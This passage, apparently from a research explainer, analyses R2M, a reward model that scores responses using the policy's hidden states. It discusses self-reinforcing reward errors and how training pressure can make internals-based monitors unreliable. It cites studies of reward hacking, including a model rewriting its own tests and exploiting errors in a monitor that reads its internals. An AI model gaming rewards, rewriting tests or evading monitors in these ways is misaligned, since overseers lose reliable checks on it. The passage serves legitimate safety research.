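The hidden states appear to contain useful information, since replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%. In the Llama run, R2M's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose to 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

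But R2M does not provide the fresh human feedback that the reply depends on. If the reward model gives a bad response 2 points and a good one 1 point, the update treats the bad response as preferred and pushes the scores further apart. The hidden states can change the ranking before the update, but if they don't, no outside label corrects it. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that human preference data are still necessary because purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. They also warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt together can settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

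### Training pressure on the policy's internals

An overseer that reads only text can be fooled only through text. R2M's score also depends on the policy's hidden states $h_\theta$, which change with the policy's weights $\theta$. The full gradient of the expected reward therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r(x,y,h_\theta)\big].$$

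The second term would raise the score of a fixed response by changing how the policy represents it. Score-only training omits this term, but its updates still change the hidden states, which affects later rewards.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that when training penalized a model based on a reading of its internals, the internals shifted in ways that made the reading less reliable, even though training used only the resulting score. By then, the model had already begun to exploit errors that the reading had from the start.

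By contrast, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suppressed hacking in a coding environment where a model could rewrite its own tests. It used hidden states to estimate whether a response was taking a shortcut, and reduced the response's advantage accordingly.

R2M's regular updates might let it follow such a shift, but they might also lock in the resulting errors, because R2M learns from its own rankings. Win rates wouldn't show which had happened. The risk extends beyond the reward, since a developer may want to use the same hidden states to check the policy for deception or other problems. The auditor built by Beigi and colleagues avoids this risk by reading the reward model's internals, which policy training can influence only through the text of a response.
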